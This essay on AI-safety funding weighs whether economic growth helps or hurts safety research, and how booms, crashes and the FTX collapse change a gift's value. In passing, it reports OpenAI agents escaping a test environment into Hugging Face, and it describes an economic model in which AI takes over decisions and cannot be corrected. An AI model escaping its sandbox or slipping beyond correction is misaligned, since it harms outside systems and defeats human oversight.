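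Competition between AI companies makes the second case more likely today, since each has reason to release its system whether or not donors fund safety research. The effect on speed could still be harmful. This effect is probably largest for research that improves current products, which companies also have the most reason to fund themselves. Theoretical work with no immediate commercial use is less likely to speed anything up, and companies are less likely to do it without donors. However, it may be irrelevant to the systems that people build.

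Sempere raises a different worry. By warning that AI could become extremely powerful, the safety community may have attracted people who wanted that power, and some of its members helped found the leading labs. He suggests that this harm, if real, may be over, because everyone now knows that AI is important. That seems right about publicity, but it doesn't answer Dickens's point about making AI more profitable.

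Donors can include possible harm in the calculation. Rethink Priorities' cost-effectiveness model, in default settings that a commenter quoted to Hazem, gives a small AI-safety project a 96.4% chance of making no difference. If the project does make a difference, there is a 70% chance that the effect is good and a 30% chance that it is bad. If the good and bad effects are equally large, the expected benefit is 40% (0.7 − 0.3) of what it would be if every effect were good. If the bad effect is more than about 2.3 times as large as the good one, the project does more harm than good on average.

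Dickens thought that adjusting such percentages mattered less than understanding how earlier safety work had gone wrong. He advised people entering the field to be able to explain why some of that work did harm and how they would avoid repeating it. A donor can ask an organisation the same questions, and also ask which companies use its research and for what.

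## Whether slower economic growth gives safety research more time

Safety research reduces the risk only if it is ready before somebody builds a dangerous AI system. Economic growth may affect how much time researchers have. A richer world can pay for more safety research, but it can also pay for more work on making AI powerful, which would bring the danger sooner.

### The race between parallel and serial work

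In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on Less Wrong that faster economic growth probably lowers humanity's chances of surviving advanced AI. He had grown up believing that growth was a huge part of human welfare, and thought this would still be roughly right if the future brought only steady technological progress. But he expected the outcome to depend on whether people learned to build safe AI before they built unsafe AI, and he thought growth would help work on unsafe AI more.

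Many teams can work on unsafe AI at once, because they can patch together a working system from separate pieces. Safe AI depends more on mathematical insights that build on one another, so adding people speeds it up less. Unsafe AI probably also gains more from computing power. Yudkowsky therefore preferred a world where unsafe AI was due in 2055 to one where it was due in 2035.

Suppose that, with today's workforce, unsafe AI needs 20 years of work that any number of people can share. Safe AI needs 16 years of insights that have to come one after another, plus two years of work that people can share. (All of these numbers are invented.)

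| Workforce on each project | Unsafe AI takes | Safe AI takes | Finished first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of today's | 40 years | 20 years | Safe AI, by 20 years |
| Today's | 20 years | 18 years | Safe AI, by 2 years |
| Twice today's | 10 years | 17 years | Unsafe AI, by 7 years |

Doubling both workforces moves safe AI from two years ahead of unsafe AI to seven years behind. If *m* is the size of each workforce relative to today's, unsafe AI takes 20 ÷ *m* years and safe AI takes 16 + 2 ÷ *m*. The two tie when *m* is 1.125, so safe AI loses its lead once the workforces grow by 12.5%.

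The participants were discussing whether a conscientious person should take or avoid chances to promote economic growth, not whether to cause a recession. One of them said that deliberate attempts to slow the world economy would probably have little effect and could be risky. Yudkowsky had his own ideas for raising growth but felt some reluctance to promote them. Another reader made an exception for the poorest countries, whose growth contributes very little to AI research.

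### What growth speeds up

The researcher Katja Grace granted Yudkowsky's other assumptions but thought growth had the opposite effect to the one he claimed. If the population stays the same, growth means each person gets more done. One researcher can then finish in a career what used to take two, and no successor has to learn the subject from scratch halfway through. Grace mentioned robotic cars and better coffee lids, which leave people more time for other things, including thinking.

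In the example, researchers who work twice as fast still finish safe AI first, in nine years, compared with 10 for unsafe AI. But a workforce more than 12.5% larger would finish unsafe AI first however fast each person worked, because speed shortens both projects in the same proportion. Grace's reply therefore works only if growth mainly makes researchers more productive and adds few new ones. Yudkowsky expected a wealthier planet to have more AI researchers, which seems right.

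Grace also acknowledged that the answer could change if growth sped up most activities but not people's ability to think. That concern is weaker now than it was in 2013. OpenAI reported in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026) that its models had proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem about waves that had been open since 1991. If computing power can now produce mathematical insight, it may help safe AI as much as unsafe AI, at least where researchers can state a safety problem as precisely as a conjecture.

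Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued that growth speeds up most of what people are trying to do, but has less effect on wars and accidents, and none on natural disasters. A faster-growing world therefore suffers fewer of these events before it reaches any given level of technology. For example, a 0.5% annual chance of a war that wrecks international cooperation adds up to about 18% over 40 years but less than 10% over 20.

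Christiano also expected a better-educated society to handle AI better. He thought someone deciding whether to run a risky system would be more likely to delay, and colleagues would be more likely to listen to a correct warning. Yudkowsky asked why faster growth would improve such decisions, since the world would face them at the same stage of scientific development but after fewer years of thought. He suggested imagining that faster growth over the previous century had produced the 2013 economy by 2003. It isn't obvious that the people in that world would be wiser, and they would have had less time to study the problem.

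Christiano thought Yudkowsky's argument required too many things to be true at once, and put their combined probability below 1%. Yudkowsky answered that anyone can make an event look improbable by dividing it into enough steps, even a moon landing that has already happened. He put the odds at between 5:1 and 10:1 that the future depends on the goals of a self-improving AI, between 2:1 and 4:1 that safe AI has the harder serial problems, and at least 10:1 that growth affects AI work. Multiplying the corresponding probabilities gives roughly 50% to 66%. They disagreed mostly about the inputs, especially whether one AI could improve itself so quickly that little else would matter.

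Other readers worried that stagnation could make people more bitter and less willing to cooperate, and that a democratic government might take technological risks to restore growth. A cold war between the United States and China would probably slow growth while speeding up military AI research. The cause of a slowdown may therefore matter more than its size.

If the shares of work going to safe and unsafe AI stay the same, and people can divide both kinds of work equally well, slower economic growth delays whichever comes first without changing the odds that it is safe AI. Some readers thought that growth makes no difference to these odds, but Yudkowsky rejected the assumption that both kinds of work can be divided equally well.

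Slower growth also helps only if people use the extra years for safety research. Wei Dai argued that safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI and receives less effort, so a delay would give safety researchers a chance to catch up. Alex HT, commenting in a later forum discussion, replied that the benefit depends on how much safety work people do, and that a poor, reckless society might do very little however long it had.

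### Growth as a way out of danger

Leopold Aschenbrenner, then at Columbia University, built an economic model of the same question. Aschenbrenner (2019), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, assumed that the annual risk of existential catastrophe, or hazard rate, follows

**hazard rate = *k* × *C*<sup>ε</sup> ÷ *H*<sup>β</sup>**

*C* is the world's total consumption, *H* is its total output of safety goods, from pollution controls to AI safety research, and *k* is a constant. The exponent ε sets how strongly consumption raises the risk, and β sets how strongly safety goods lower it. In the main simulation, ε is 0.4 and β is 0.3, so the risk rises by about 7% if consumption and the output of safety goods both double. To keep the risk constant while consumption doubles, society has to produce about 2.5 times as many safety goods.

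Once people in the model are rich enough, they choose to move workers and scientists from making consumer goods to making the world safer. They do so because, as they get richer, each extra dollar of consumption matters less to them and staying alive to enjoy their wealth matters more. Aschenbrenner's example starts with someone who consumes $20,000 a year and values a year of life at $80,000. Under the simulation's formula, quadrupling that person's consumption raises the value of a year of life to about $800,000.

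The risk first rises and then falls as the economy grows, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve. The probability of long-run survival depends on the area under this curve. Faster growth makes the risk rise sooner, but it also leads people to start paying for safety earlier, which can reduce that area. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the aim as quickly reaching a world rich enough to "pivot hard to safety".

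Aschenbrenner simulated faster growth by raising population growth, which drives the model's economy, from 1% to 2% a year for 30 years. The chance of long-run survival rose from 19.3% to 20.8%. A temporary boom, with 40 years of 2% population growth followed by 40 years of none, lowered the chance by about 0.17 percentage points, because it added risk without making the world permanently richer.

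These results depend on the exponents. If β is larger than ε, growth reduces the risk even when the share spent on safety stays constant. If ε is much larger than β, catastrophe is inevitable whatever people do. Aschenbrenner thought the evidence pointed to the cases in between, but he found no good data on safety spending and acknowledged that inevitable catastrophe was "surprisingly possible".

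The timescale is a more serious problem when the risk comes from AI. In the simulation, faster growth leaves the annual risk higher for hundreds of years before the benefit appears. Alex HT pointed out that if AI arrives in the next 50 to 100 years, the benefit may never come. A participant in another forum discussion, *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, thought the result would probably not hold if the peak in risk was high enough, as it might be with advanced AI.

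Carl Shulman objected that the model treats safety as something humanity chooses collectively. A world that decided this way would have no nuclear arsenals, because nobody would choose to pay for them. Real governments and companies take risks because they fear their rivals, and getting richer doesn't remove that fear. This objection seems especially strong for AI, given the competition between companies.

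### Risk from technology instead of consumption

Aschenbrenner's formula also makes the risk depend on how much people consume rather than on what they know how to make. In the comments on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* (2019), leopold's forum post announcing the paper, Alex HT suggested that some of the risk should depend on technology. Once people know how to build a dangerous AI, it may not matter whether they build one or a hundred.

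A commenter, riceissa, asked what would happen if growth stopped for 1,000 years. Under the formula, the annual risk would stay the same, but riceissa expected it to fall because nobody would be inventing new dangers. The economist Philip Trammell, who had supervised Aschenbrenner's work, agreed that the model left out experiments that might go wrong. But he guessed that most of today's risk comes from things that already exist, such as nuclear weapons, so stopping growth might only lower the risk from 1% to 0.8% per century.

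Trammell and Aschenbrenner later rebuilt the model in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), where the hazard rate depends on the level of technology and on how much potential consumption society gives up for safety. They distinguish state risk, which comes from having a dangerous technology, from transition risk, which comes from developing one. riceissa had earlier compared growth to moving through rain. Running keeps a person drier than walking if the rain is falling, as with state risk, but makes no difference if the drops hang motionless in the air, as with the simplest kind of transition risk.

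In the paper's main example of state risk, humanity has a 65% chance of long-run survival. Jumping ten years ahead raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points, because it avoids ten years of risk at just over 0.1% a year. Permanent stagnation would make catastrophe certain, because even a small annual risk will eventually be realised if it continues forever.

The effect of faster progress on total transition risk depends on how much it raises the annual risk. If doubling the speed of progress doubles the annual risk, the total stays the same because each stage lasts half as long. If doubling the speed quadruples the annual risk, the total doubles. A good policy response can make faster progress safer than these calculations imply, but only if society is already giving up consumption for safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn that other plausible models may not give the same result.

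Trammell and Aschenbrenner mostly consider growth that brings forward every relevant technology equally. They also give an example in which dangerous technology speeds up while safety improves on a fixed schedule. In that example, faster growth can reduce the chance of survival to zero. Yudkowsky's claim that safe AI depends on serial insights is a reason to think the real world resembles this example. The model shows why the balance between danger and safety matters, but a donor can't use it to determine whether growth speeds up AI safety research as much as dangerous AI research.

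In its newest version, *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) concludes that the risk-minimising growth rate is typically positive and may easily be high. A passage quoted in *Strategy* (2026), a blog post about the paper, adds that faster growth does increase transition risk if the danger rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation. A race between AI companies could plausibly meet that condition, since hurried teams have less time to learn from one experiment before starting the next.

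None of this makes promoting growth a better use of a donation than safety research. Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours asked Aschenbrenner whether extra safety spending might do much more good, given how little the world spends on it. Aschenbrenner agreed that it might, but said that some safety spending has only a temporary effect, whereas a permanently richer society keeps paying for more safety. Safety research is probably still the better choice for a small donor, because the donation would be a much larger share of the total. A gift of $100,000 is about one part in 18,500 of this year's estimated AI-safety funding, but only about a billionth of the world economy.

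### Growth after transformative AI

In these models, wealth leads to safety because people decide how to spend it. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, consider what happens if AI makes those decisions instead. They define transformative AI as AI that can do every economically valuable task better than humans. They expect a growth explosion only if people also hand over the important decisions to AI, because slow human judgement would otherwise limit growth.

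After such a takeover, humanity could die out because the AI has the wrong goals from the start, or because its goals go wrong later and nobody can correct them. If the first has a 30% chance of happening, and the second has a 30% chance when the first doesn't happen, the total risk is 51%. AI could also cause gradual harm as the economy grows, for example through pollution, without doing enough to prevent it.

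For this gradual danger, the 2025 version of the paper assumes that the annual risk rises with the logarithm of consumption. Humanity's expected remaining lifespan is then √(π ÷ (2*eg*)), where *e* is the strength of the link between consumption and risk and *g* is the growth rate. If *e* is 0.001, an invented value, humanity lasts 177 years on average with 5% growth and 72 years with 30% growth. Faster growth is harmful here because, unlike Aschenbrenner's consumers, the AI doesn't respond to the danger by buying more safety.

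In the same version, a benevolent planner chooses how much extinction risk to accept in return for 30% growth. With fairly cautious preferences and a 3% discount rate, the planner would accept an immediate risk of at most about one in 100,000. The planner would accept certain extinction in the future only if it was at least 379 years away.

Those limits are so strict partly because of how the calculation measures welfare. The published figures imply that consumption starts at about 47,000 times the level at which life is no better than death, as it would for someone who has $47,000 a year and would find life no better than death on $1 a year. That person already has 99.998% of the highest possible welfare, so even unlimited wealth could add almost nothing. If the threshold were $1,000 a year, the acceptable immediate risk in the same calculation would rise to just over 1%.

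Another of the published results can't be right. In it, the planner accepts a 30% chance of immediate extinction if a further 30% risk comes at least 1,785 years later, although the planner is supposed to refuse any immediate risk above one in 100,000. The numerical method probably failed in that case. The broader conclusion, that faster growth is a poor reason to accept a substantial risk of extinction, doesn't depend on this result.

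### Whether AI progress still follows the economy

The 2013 argument relied on the assumption that faster economic growth speeds up AI research. Readers at the time doubted this, because AI research is such a small part of the economy that a change in priorities could easily outweigh a change in growth. One reader also pointed out that computing had kept improving quickly while other technologies stagnated.

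AI funding now seems less closely tied to economic growth. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips for advanced AI, doubled its quarterly revenue in a year, as Xinhua reported in *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (November 2026). At the long-run growth rate of 1.75% that Growiec and Prettner use, an economy takes about 40 years to double. If AI funding had kept pace with the economy, ten years of 4% growth would have left it only a third higher than ten years of 1% growth.

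The models are also improving faster. OpenAI has published its record of pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, here OpenAI's own code. METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026) that this loss has fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025. Standard scaling laws, which relate a model's loss to the resources used to train it, would suggest a slowdown. The data cover one company and one kind of text, and a lower loss doesn't translate directly into more dangerous abilities. Still, ordinary economic growth can't explain a change that large.

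It is less clear how much of the acceleration comes from AI doing the research. OpenAI's agents completed an estimated 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff gave them in October, up from 23% in March. But according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026), Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up from AI in its own progress and attributed one unusually strong model to more computing and organisational investment. Google DeepMind's chief later said AI's help in building new models was a major factor in the company's recent gains.

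*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Epoch AI, October 2026) reports a test in which two models tried to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they hadn't seen. One achieved 15% of the human method's gain and the other 2%. AI seems to be speeding up the routine parts of research more than the inventive parts, so investment probably still explains much of the progress. Whether investment or automation drives it, the pace of progress depends far more on the AI industry itself than on whether the wider economy grows by 1% or 4%. A severe slump could still slow AI by frightening investors.

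### What an added researcher-year is worth

Yudkowsky thinks slower growth improves humanity's chances, but it doesn't always make an added researcher-year more valuable. Suppose safe AI is equally likely to be ready on any day between 12 and 22 years from now, and one more researcher-year brings that day forward by a day. If unsafe AI arrives in 10 years, the extra work comes too late. If it arrives in 20 years, the extra work has about a 1 in 3,650 chance of determining whether safe AI is ready first. If it arrives in 40 years, safe AI would have been ready anyway. A researcher-year is worth most when safe and unsafe AI are likely to arrive at about the same time. A donor who expects fast growth should therefore prefer work that can be useful soon.

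If Grace is right, and growth makes everyone more productive without adding many people, safety researchers and people building unsafe AI both get more done per year in a fast-growing economy. The added safety work is then worth about the same under fast and slow growth, but it happens sooner.

In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model of state risk, slow growth can make safety research more valuable because the danger lasts longer. If an added researcher-year lowers the annual risk by a tenth of a microdoom for as long as the danger lasts, it averts about five microdooms when growth ends the danger in 50 years and about ten when the danger lasts a century. The slower world is still worse to live in. With transition risk, if the speed of growth doesn't affect the total danger, it doesn't affect the value of the research either.

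If AI progress now depends mainly on AI investment and AI-assisted research, as the 2026 evidence suggests, the economy's overall growth rate hardly affects the value of a researcher-year. That value depends more on whether AI speeds up safety research as much as it speeds up research that makes AI more powerful. A lab can measure pretraining loss automatically, but nobody has an equally simple measure of whether a powerful system is safe, so safety research may fall behind even if both fields have the same tools. Before funding a five-year project, a donor should ask which results would be ready if powerful AI arrived within two years.

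## How a boom or an economic collapse changes the value of a donation

Ordinary changes in economic growth may hardly affect AI research, but a boom or a crash could change the value of a donation several times over. There are four main channels:

- **How much other donors give.** When they give more, both *n* and *u* in the formula for added researcher-years tend to fall.
- **What a researcher's time costs.** This is *c*, which depends partly on what frontier labs pay.
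- **How fast companies build more powerful AI.** This determines how long the research has to become useful.
- **Whether the organisation and its work survive.** Research that disappears before anyone uses it reduces no risk.

In a boom, other donors give more, researchers cost more and AI arrives sooner, all of which tend to make an extra gift less valuable. On the other hand, the organisation is unlikely to close.

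### The wealth that donors expect from AI

The usual starting point is a rough calculation by Nan Ransohoff, who leads work on public goods at the payments company Stripe. *The third wave of American philanthropy* (Ransohoff, 2026) adds up three pools of money at May 2026 valuations.

| Pool | How Ransohoff calculated it | Value |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% of an $850 billion company | about $220 billion |
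| Anthropic's seven co-founders | 80% of a 13% stake in a $900 billion company | about $90 billion |
| Anthropic's staff | an older estimate of their charitable accounts, adjusted for the company's growth | about $60 billion |

If the donors spend 10% of the $370 billion total each year, they will give away $37 billion annually across all causes. Ransohoff thought annual giving could approach $100 billion if the companies doubled in value and the donors spent 15%, but warned that either company could fail, as FTX did.

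Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that the co-founders' pledge to give away 80% of their equity was worth $112 billion at the offer price. *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (MarketWatch, 2026) reports that the shares were offered at $83, opened at $111.50 and closed the first week at $88.30. The pledge was therefore worth about $150 billion when trading opened and $119 billion at the end of that week. The $31 billion difference is about 17 times this year's estimated funding for AI safety.

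The company also plans to commit 5% of its shares, worth about $59 billion at Friday's price, to a new Public Benefit Fund. According to Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), stockholders still have to approve this, and the board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by half. If the board does so the first time, the fund's stake will be worth 2.1 times as much, although the share price will have risen by only half. However, the fund may not pay for much independent safety research. Anthropic keeps its own safety research inside the company, and its main example of how the fund might be used is helping workers who lose out to AI.

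Staff donations also depend on the share price. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, reports that Anthropic matched early employees' donations three to one, and that about half of all staff take part in donation matching. Since the company matches donated shares with more shares, a charity can receive $4 million when an early employee donates $1 million in shares. If the share price halves before the donation, the charity receives $2 million from the same number of shares.

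### Why pledged wealth is not yet spending

Many Anthropic employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until the spring, according to Pollard. Staff and other insiders could sell up to 315 million shares on the first day of trading. MarketWatch lists another 1.3 billion that they can sell in four stages between 15 December and 2 February, and 1.7 billion more after the company reports its annual results. The rest follow over the next year.

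The share price can change a lot while employees wait to sell. The Information's *Cerebras’ Lockups Hold a Lesson for Anthropic Employees* describes how shares in Cerebras, an AI chip maker, fell sharply in the six months after its listing, hurting staff who had held on to them. If the same happens at Anthropic, charities will receive less from its employees.

Employees who do give may put the money in a donor-advised fund, take the tax deduction immediately and choose a charity years later. American donor-advised funds hold more than $300 billion and pay out about a quarter of it a year, according to Fortune (2026). In Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, the political theorist Rob Reich objected that the law sets no minimum payout and that the companies running these funds earn fees on whatever stays in them. Alexander Berger, the head of Coefficient Giving, was less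 worried because the average payout is around 20%. Reich replied that, despite this average, some owners could leave their accounts untouched for a lifetime. Even at 20% a year, about half of a gift would remain after three years, before any investment growth.

Reich also said that wealthy people have tended to give away only 1% to 1.5% a year. At those rates, the $370 billion would produce $4 billion to $6 billion a year instead of $37 billion. This estimate is probably too low, because Reich's rates seem to describe giving out of private wealth, whereas much of the $370 billion already belongs to a foundation or sits in charitable accounts.

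The co-founders' pledge is closer to the cases Reich had in mind. The 25 most generous American donors had given away 16% of their current wealth, according to Bridgespan (2024). If Anthropic's co-founders gave 16% of their shares, charities would get $22 billion at the offer price, not the $112 billion they would get if the pledge were kept. But Reich acknowledged that people who expect AI to transform the world within ten years have a reason to give sooner than earlier billionaires did.

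### How much of it could reach AI safety

*AI safety philanthropic capital* (Chuzeville, 2026) uses a scenario model to estimate how much of this money could go to AI safety, strictly defined. The model includes the OpenAI Foundation's stake and the Anthropic founders' wealth, but not the wealth of Anthropic's other staff.

| Base case | Amount |
|---|---|
| Funding available in 2027 | $0.41 billion |
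| Funding available each year from 2028 | $6.84 billion |
| What the field could use well in 2028 | $0.92 billion |
| Money left waiting from 2028 to 2032 | about $20 billion |
| First year the field could use all of it | 2033 |

These figures imply that the founders would send 4.7% of their pledged wealth to AI safety every year, and the OpenAI Foundation 1.4%. Nobody knows whether they will. Chuzeville calls the model a scenario, not a forecast. It predates the listing, so some of the money could arrive before 2028.

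The model probably underestimates how much the field can use. Its figure for the whole field in 2025 is $220 million, but Coefficient Giving alone committed $351 million that year to technical safety, security and training. Its figure for 2028, $920 million, is half of this year's estimated funding. Part of the gap may come from the strict definition, but the true backlog could be much smaller than $20 billion.

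If there is a backlog of unspent money in 2028, a small donor's extra dollar for research may do little but add to it. Money that helps the field spend the backlog could do much more. Suppose a $300,000 gift pays for a grantmaker who directs $30 million that would otherwise have waited a year, losing 5% of its value. The gift then saves $1.5 million, five times its cost. (The salary and the 5% are invented.) If the boom ends before the grantmaker starts, there may be no extra money to direct.

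### When the funding and AI shares fall together

Donors already fund some of the outside scrutiny of AI companies. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in Redwood Research and METR, and three of their researchers spent six days on its premises. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* points out that money for such work will increasingly come from shares in the companies under investigation. If those shares fall, there will be less money for checking AI at a time when, in TNW's view, more checking is needed.

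The first half of that argument is sound. Suppose AI shares lose 60% of their value, other fortunes lose 20%, and every donor cuts back in proportion. If the only part of this year's $1.85 billion that depends on AI shares is the OpenAI Foundation's estimated $250 million, total funding falls by 25%. If the field instead received $4 billion a year from AI shares and $1 billion from other fortunes, the same crash would cut its funding by 52%. (The falls and the second mixture are invented.)

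An economic collapse might not increase the need for outside checks. A company short of money might cut its safety team and rush out products, but it might also train fewer powerful models.

The timing of a crash also matters. In Chuzeville's base case, losing 80% of the funding in 2028 would leave $1.37 billion, still more than the field could use that year, so the crash would reduce the unspent money before it reduced research. A crash in early 2027 would do far more damage if organisations had hired people in expectation of gifts that donors hadn't yet made.

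The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in November, describes AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warns that stress in one area is increasingly likely to spread to another. (Financing is circular when, for example, a chipmaker invests in an AI company that uses the money to buy its chips.) The largest cloud companies will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds this year, over twice last year's amount, according to Dow Jones' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). That is about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. Donors who own no AI shares may still lose money in an AI crash if they or their banks have lent to the companies building data centres.

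### The collapse of FTX

The field suddenly lost a large funder when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was a leading supporter of effective altruism and was later sentenced to 25 years in prison for fraud. FTX's charitable arm had launched the Future Fund that February and planned to give away between $100 million and $1 billion that year, according to the EA Forum's *Future Fund* page. The fund had made around $100 million in grants by the time FTX collapsed.

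The fund's whole team resigned within days. In an open letter, they wrote that there were "many committed grants that the Future Fund will be unable to honor" (quoted in Fortune, 2022). Another Fortune (2022) article, on the fund's close ties to its grantees, listed grants of $13.9 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism and $15 million to Longview.

Some organisations also had to give back money. Effective Ventures, the charity that housed several effective altruist projects, agreed to pay $26.8 million to FTX's bankruptcy estate (Baird, 2024). This equalled everything it had received from FTX in 2022, according to Batycka's *FTX-backed charity returns $27m following Bankman-Fried’s fraud revelation*. After settling, Effective Ventures announced that it would spin off its projects as separate organisations. BERI, the Berkeley nonprofit that once sponsored MATS, returned all of its FTX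 money.

Consider a hypothetical small group that had $300,000 in the bank, $200,000 of it from FTX, and spent $40,000 a month. It seemed to have more than seven months to find new funding, but after repaying FTX it had only two and a half. A $100,000 gift from another donor would then have doubled its remaining time. The same gift would have mattered much less a month earlier, when FTX was still offering money.

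Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the remaining large funder, couldn't fill the gap at once. It invited applications from groups that had lost FTX money, but paused most new commitments to reducing long-term risks while it reconsidered its standards. Meta's share price fell by almost two thirds in 2022, so the Facebook fortune behind Open Philanthropy had shrunk as well. By 2025, Coefficient Giving was committing more than three times as much to AI safety in a year as the Future Fund had granted to all causes, but this came too late for anyone who had left the field in 2023.

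One writer on a forum for effective altruists recalled that many people had quit well-paid jobs in 2022 to start AI-safety organisations. When the extra money vanished, more people were competing for roughly the old amount, and good projects found it harder to get funding. The writer guessed that perhaps hundreds of people came to regret their career decisions. The mechanism is plausible, though, and the same thing could happen again if organisations hire on the basis of Anthropic's share price.

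A fall in AI shares would be less destructive than FTX's collapse in one respect, because grantees would lose only the money they were still expecting. FTX's creditors could also reclaim past gifts, since the money had come from a fraudulent and bankrupt company. A donor whose Anthropic shares lose value has no such claim on gifts already made.

### Four kinds of downturn

The effect of a downturn depends on what collapses. The table shows the most likely direction of each channel.

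| | Other donors' giving | Cost of a researcher's time | Speed of AI development | Survival of organisations and their work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI shares fall alone | falls sharply | falls somewhat | slows after a delay | most survive with cuts |
| Ordinary recession | falls slightly | falls slightly | changes little | nearly all survive |
| Long depression | falls for years | falls a lot | probably slows a lot | many close, but their papers survive |
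| Breakdown of industrial society | stops | has no useful price | stops for decades or longer | organisations disappear and much work is lost |

**AI shares fall alone.** Technology shares can collapse without the wider economy collapsing too. The Nasdaq index lost more than three quarters of its value between 2000 and 2002, while the United States had only a mild recession.

After such a fall, donors with AI shares give less, so *n* and *u* both rise. A large funder would probably protect its favourite organisations and cut its weakest grants. A small gift to one of the favourites might still displace the funder's money, but that money would go to a better project than before. In the Long-Term Future Fund's ranking of possible grants, the projects at the margin were likewise stronger when the fund had less money.

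An economic collapse would make researchers cheaper to hire because labs pay partly in shares. If a $1 million offer includes $600,000 in shares and the shares lose 60% of their value, the offer is worth $640,000. That is still far above a nonprofit salary, so layoffs would probably have a bigger effect. A safety researcher who has been laid off by a lab is much less likely to be doing similar work without the donation, which raises *a*.

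In a crash, AI development would slow as companies found it harder to borrow, but not immediately, since the chips they had already bought would keep working. If one company failed, another could buy its chips cheaply. One campaigner against AI companies has argued that donors should fund protest groups at the first signs of a crash, when the companies are weak. The argument is plausible for groups seeking new laws, although governments might want to rescue a struggling industry.

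In an ordinary recession, a 3% fall in national income might reduce total charitable giving by about 3%, since giving roughly follows income. A 2011 paper by the economists John List and Yana Peysakhovich, *Charitable donations are more responsive to stock market booms than busts*, suggests that donors cut their giving less readily when the stock market falls than they increase it when the market rises. AI safety is less typical because a few fortunes pay for most of it, so their owners' share prices matter more than national income.

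In a recession, nonprofits would find hiring slightly easier, and most could survive a year or two on their reserves. AI development might barely slow, since companies such as Google can pay for research out of profits from other products. However, the Bank of England notes that AI investment has supported global growth. A fall in AI shares could therefore cause the recession, and funding would then drop much further.

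**A long depression.** Several bad years would exhaust most organisations' savings. Even a group that met MIRI's target of two years' reserves would have to close after two years without new gifts. Its papers would still be online, but its team would break up and much of the team's knowledge would be lost. For a donor who could still give, *n* would be close to 1, and many good researchers would be willing to work for low pay. If prices fell, as they did in the early 1930s, each dollar would buy even more, whereas high inflation would reduce the real value of reserves.

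An economic collapse would probably delay AI, because private investors would have less to spend on computing. But the economic historian Alexander Field argued in *The Most Technologically Progressive Decade of the Century* (2003) that American technology advanced faster during the Depression than in any comparable period. Governments might also fund AI to try to restore growth or for military use. If they did, safety researchers would lose their donors and gain little extra time.

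A nuclear war or an extremely severe pandemic could break down industrial society, stopping the factories, power grids and trade that AI depends on. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, can build the machines needed to make the most advanced chips, so AI development would stop long before people ran out of simpler technology. In that sense, a breakdown would give humanity more time before advanced AI arrives.

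The extra time would be useful only if people recovered. Luisa Rodriguez's 2020 essay *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction (within decades)?* considers catastrophes that kill 50%, 90% and 99.99% of the population. Rodriguez found extinction extremely unlikely in the milder cases and fairly unlikely even in the worst, since scattered groups would have stored food and could relearn farming. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill also expected humanity to recover, but he worried that survivors might find it hard to industrialise again because humanity has already burned much of the easily reached coal.

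Research from before the breakdown might not help survivors. Most of it exists only on computers that need electricity and spare parts. In 2020, the software company GitHub stored a copy of its public code in an Arctic mine, on film designed to last 1,000 years, but readers would need a computer to decode most of it. Lewis Dartnell's *The Knowledge* (2014), a guide to rebuilding civilisation, starts with needs such as food, clean water and medicine. Survivors would have little reason to preserve a paper on unwanted behaviour in language models.

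Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is an 80% chance that industrial society recovers from a collapse, a 5% chance that a given piece of safety research survives and somebody finds it, and a 20% chance that it applies to the AI they eventually build. Multiplying these shows that a gift would keep 0.8% of its value. The collapse would also delay AI, which may be good or bad for humanity, but the donor didn't cause the delay and can't count it as a benefit of the gift.

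### A weighted calculation

A donor can combine the scenarios by estimating a gift's value in each, relative to its value if the boom continues. The numbers below are invented. A number above 1 means that the channel makes the gift more valuable, and multiplying the numbers for the four channels gives the gift's relative value.

| Scenario | Probability | Other donors | Cost | Time | Survival | Value of the gift | Probability × value |
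|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boom continues | 60% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.60 |
| AI shares fall alone | 25% | 2 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.95 | 2.5 | 0.63 |
| Ordinary recession | 10% | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1 | 1 | 1.2 | 0.12 |
| Long depression | 4% | 5 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 6 | 0.24 |
| Breakdown | 1% | – | – | – | – | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| **Expected value** | | | | | | | **1.59** |

The figures for time are based on the assumption that safety research is running late, so a delay to AI makes the research more useful. Someone who expects the research to be ready well before it is needed should use numbers below 1.

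A donor who considered only the most likely scenario would value the gift at 1 instead of its expected value of 1.59. Moving five percentage points of probability from the boom to a long depression raises the expected value to 1.84. Moving them to a fall in AI shares instead raises it to 1.66, and moving them to a breakdown lowers it to 1.54. The change is proportional to the difference between the gift's value in the new scenario and its value in the boom.

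The gift is worth most in a long depression, when other donors have little to give. Such a depression has only a 4% chance of happening but accounts for 15% of the gift's expected value. A fall in AI shares accounts for more because it is much more likely.

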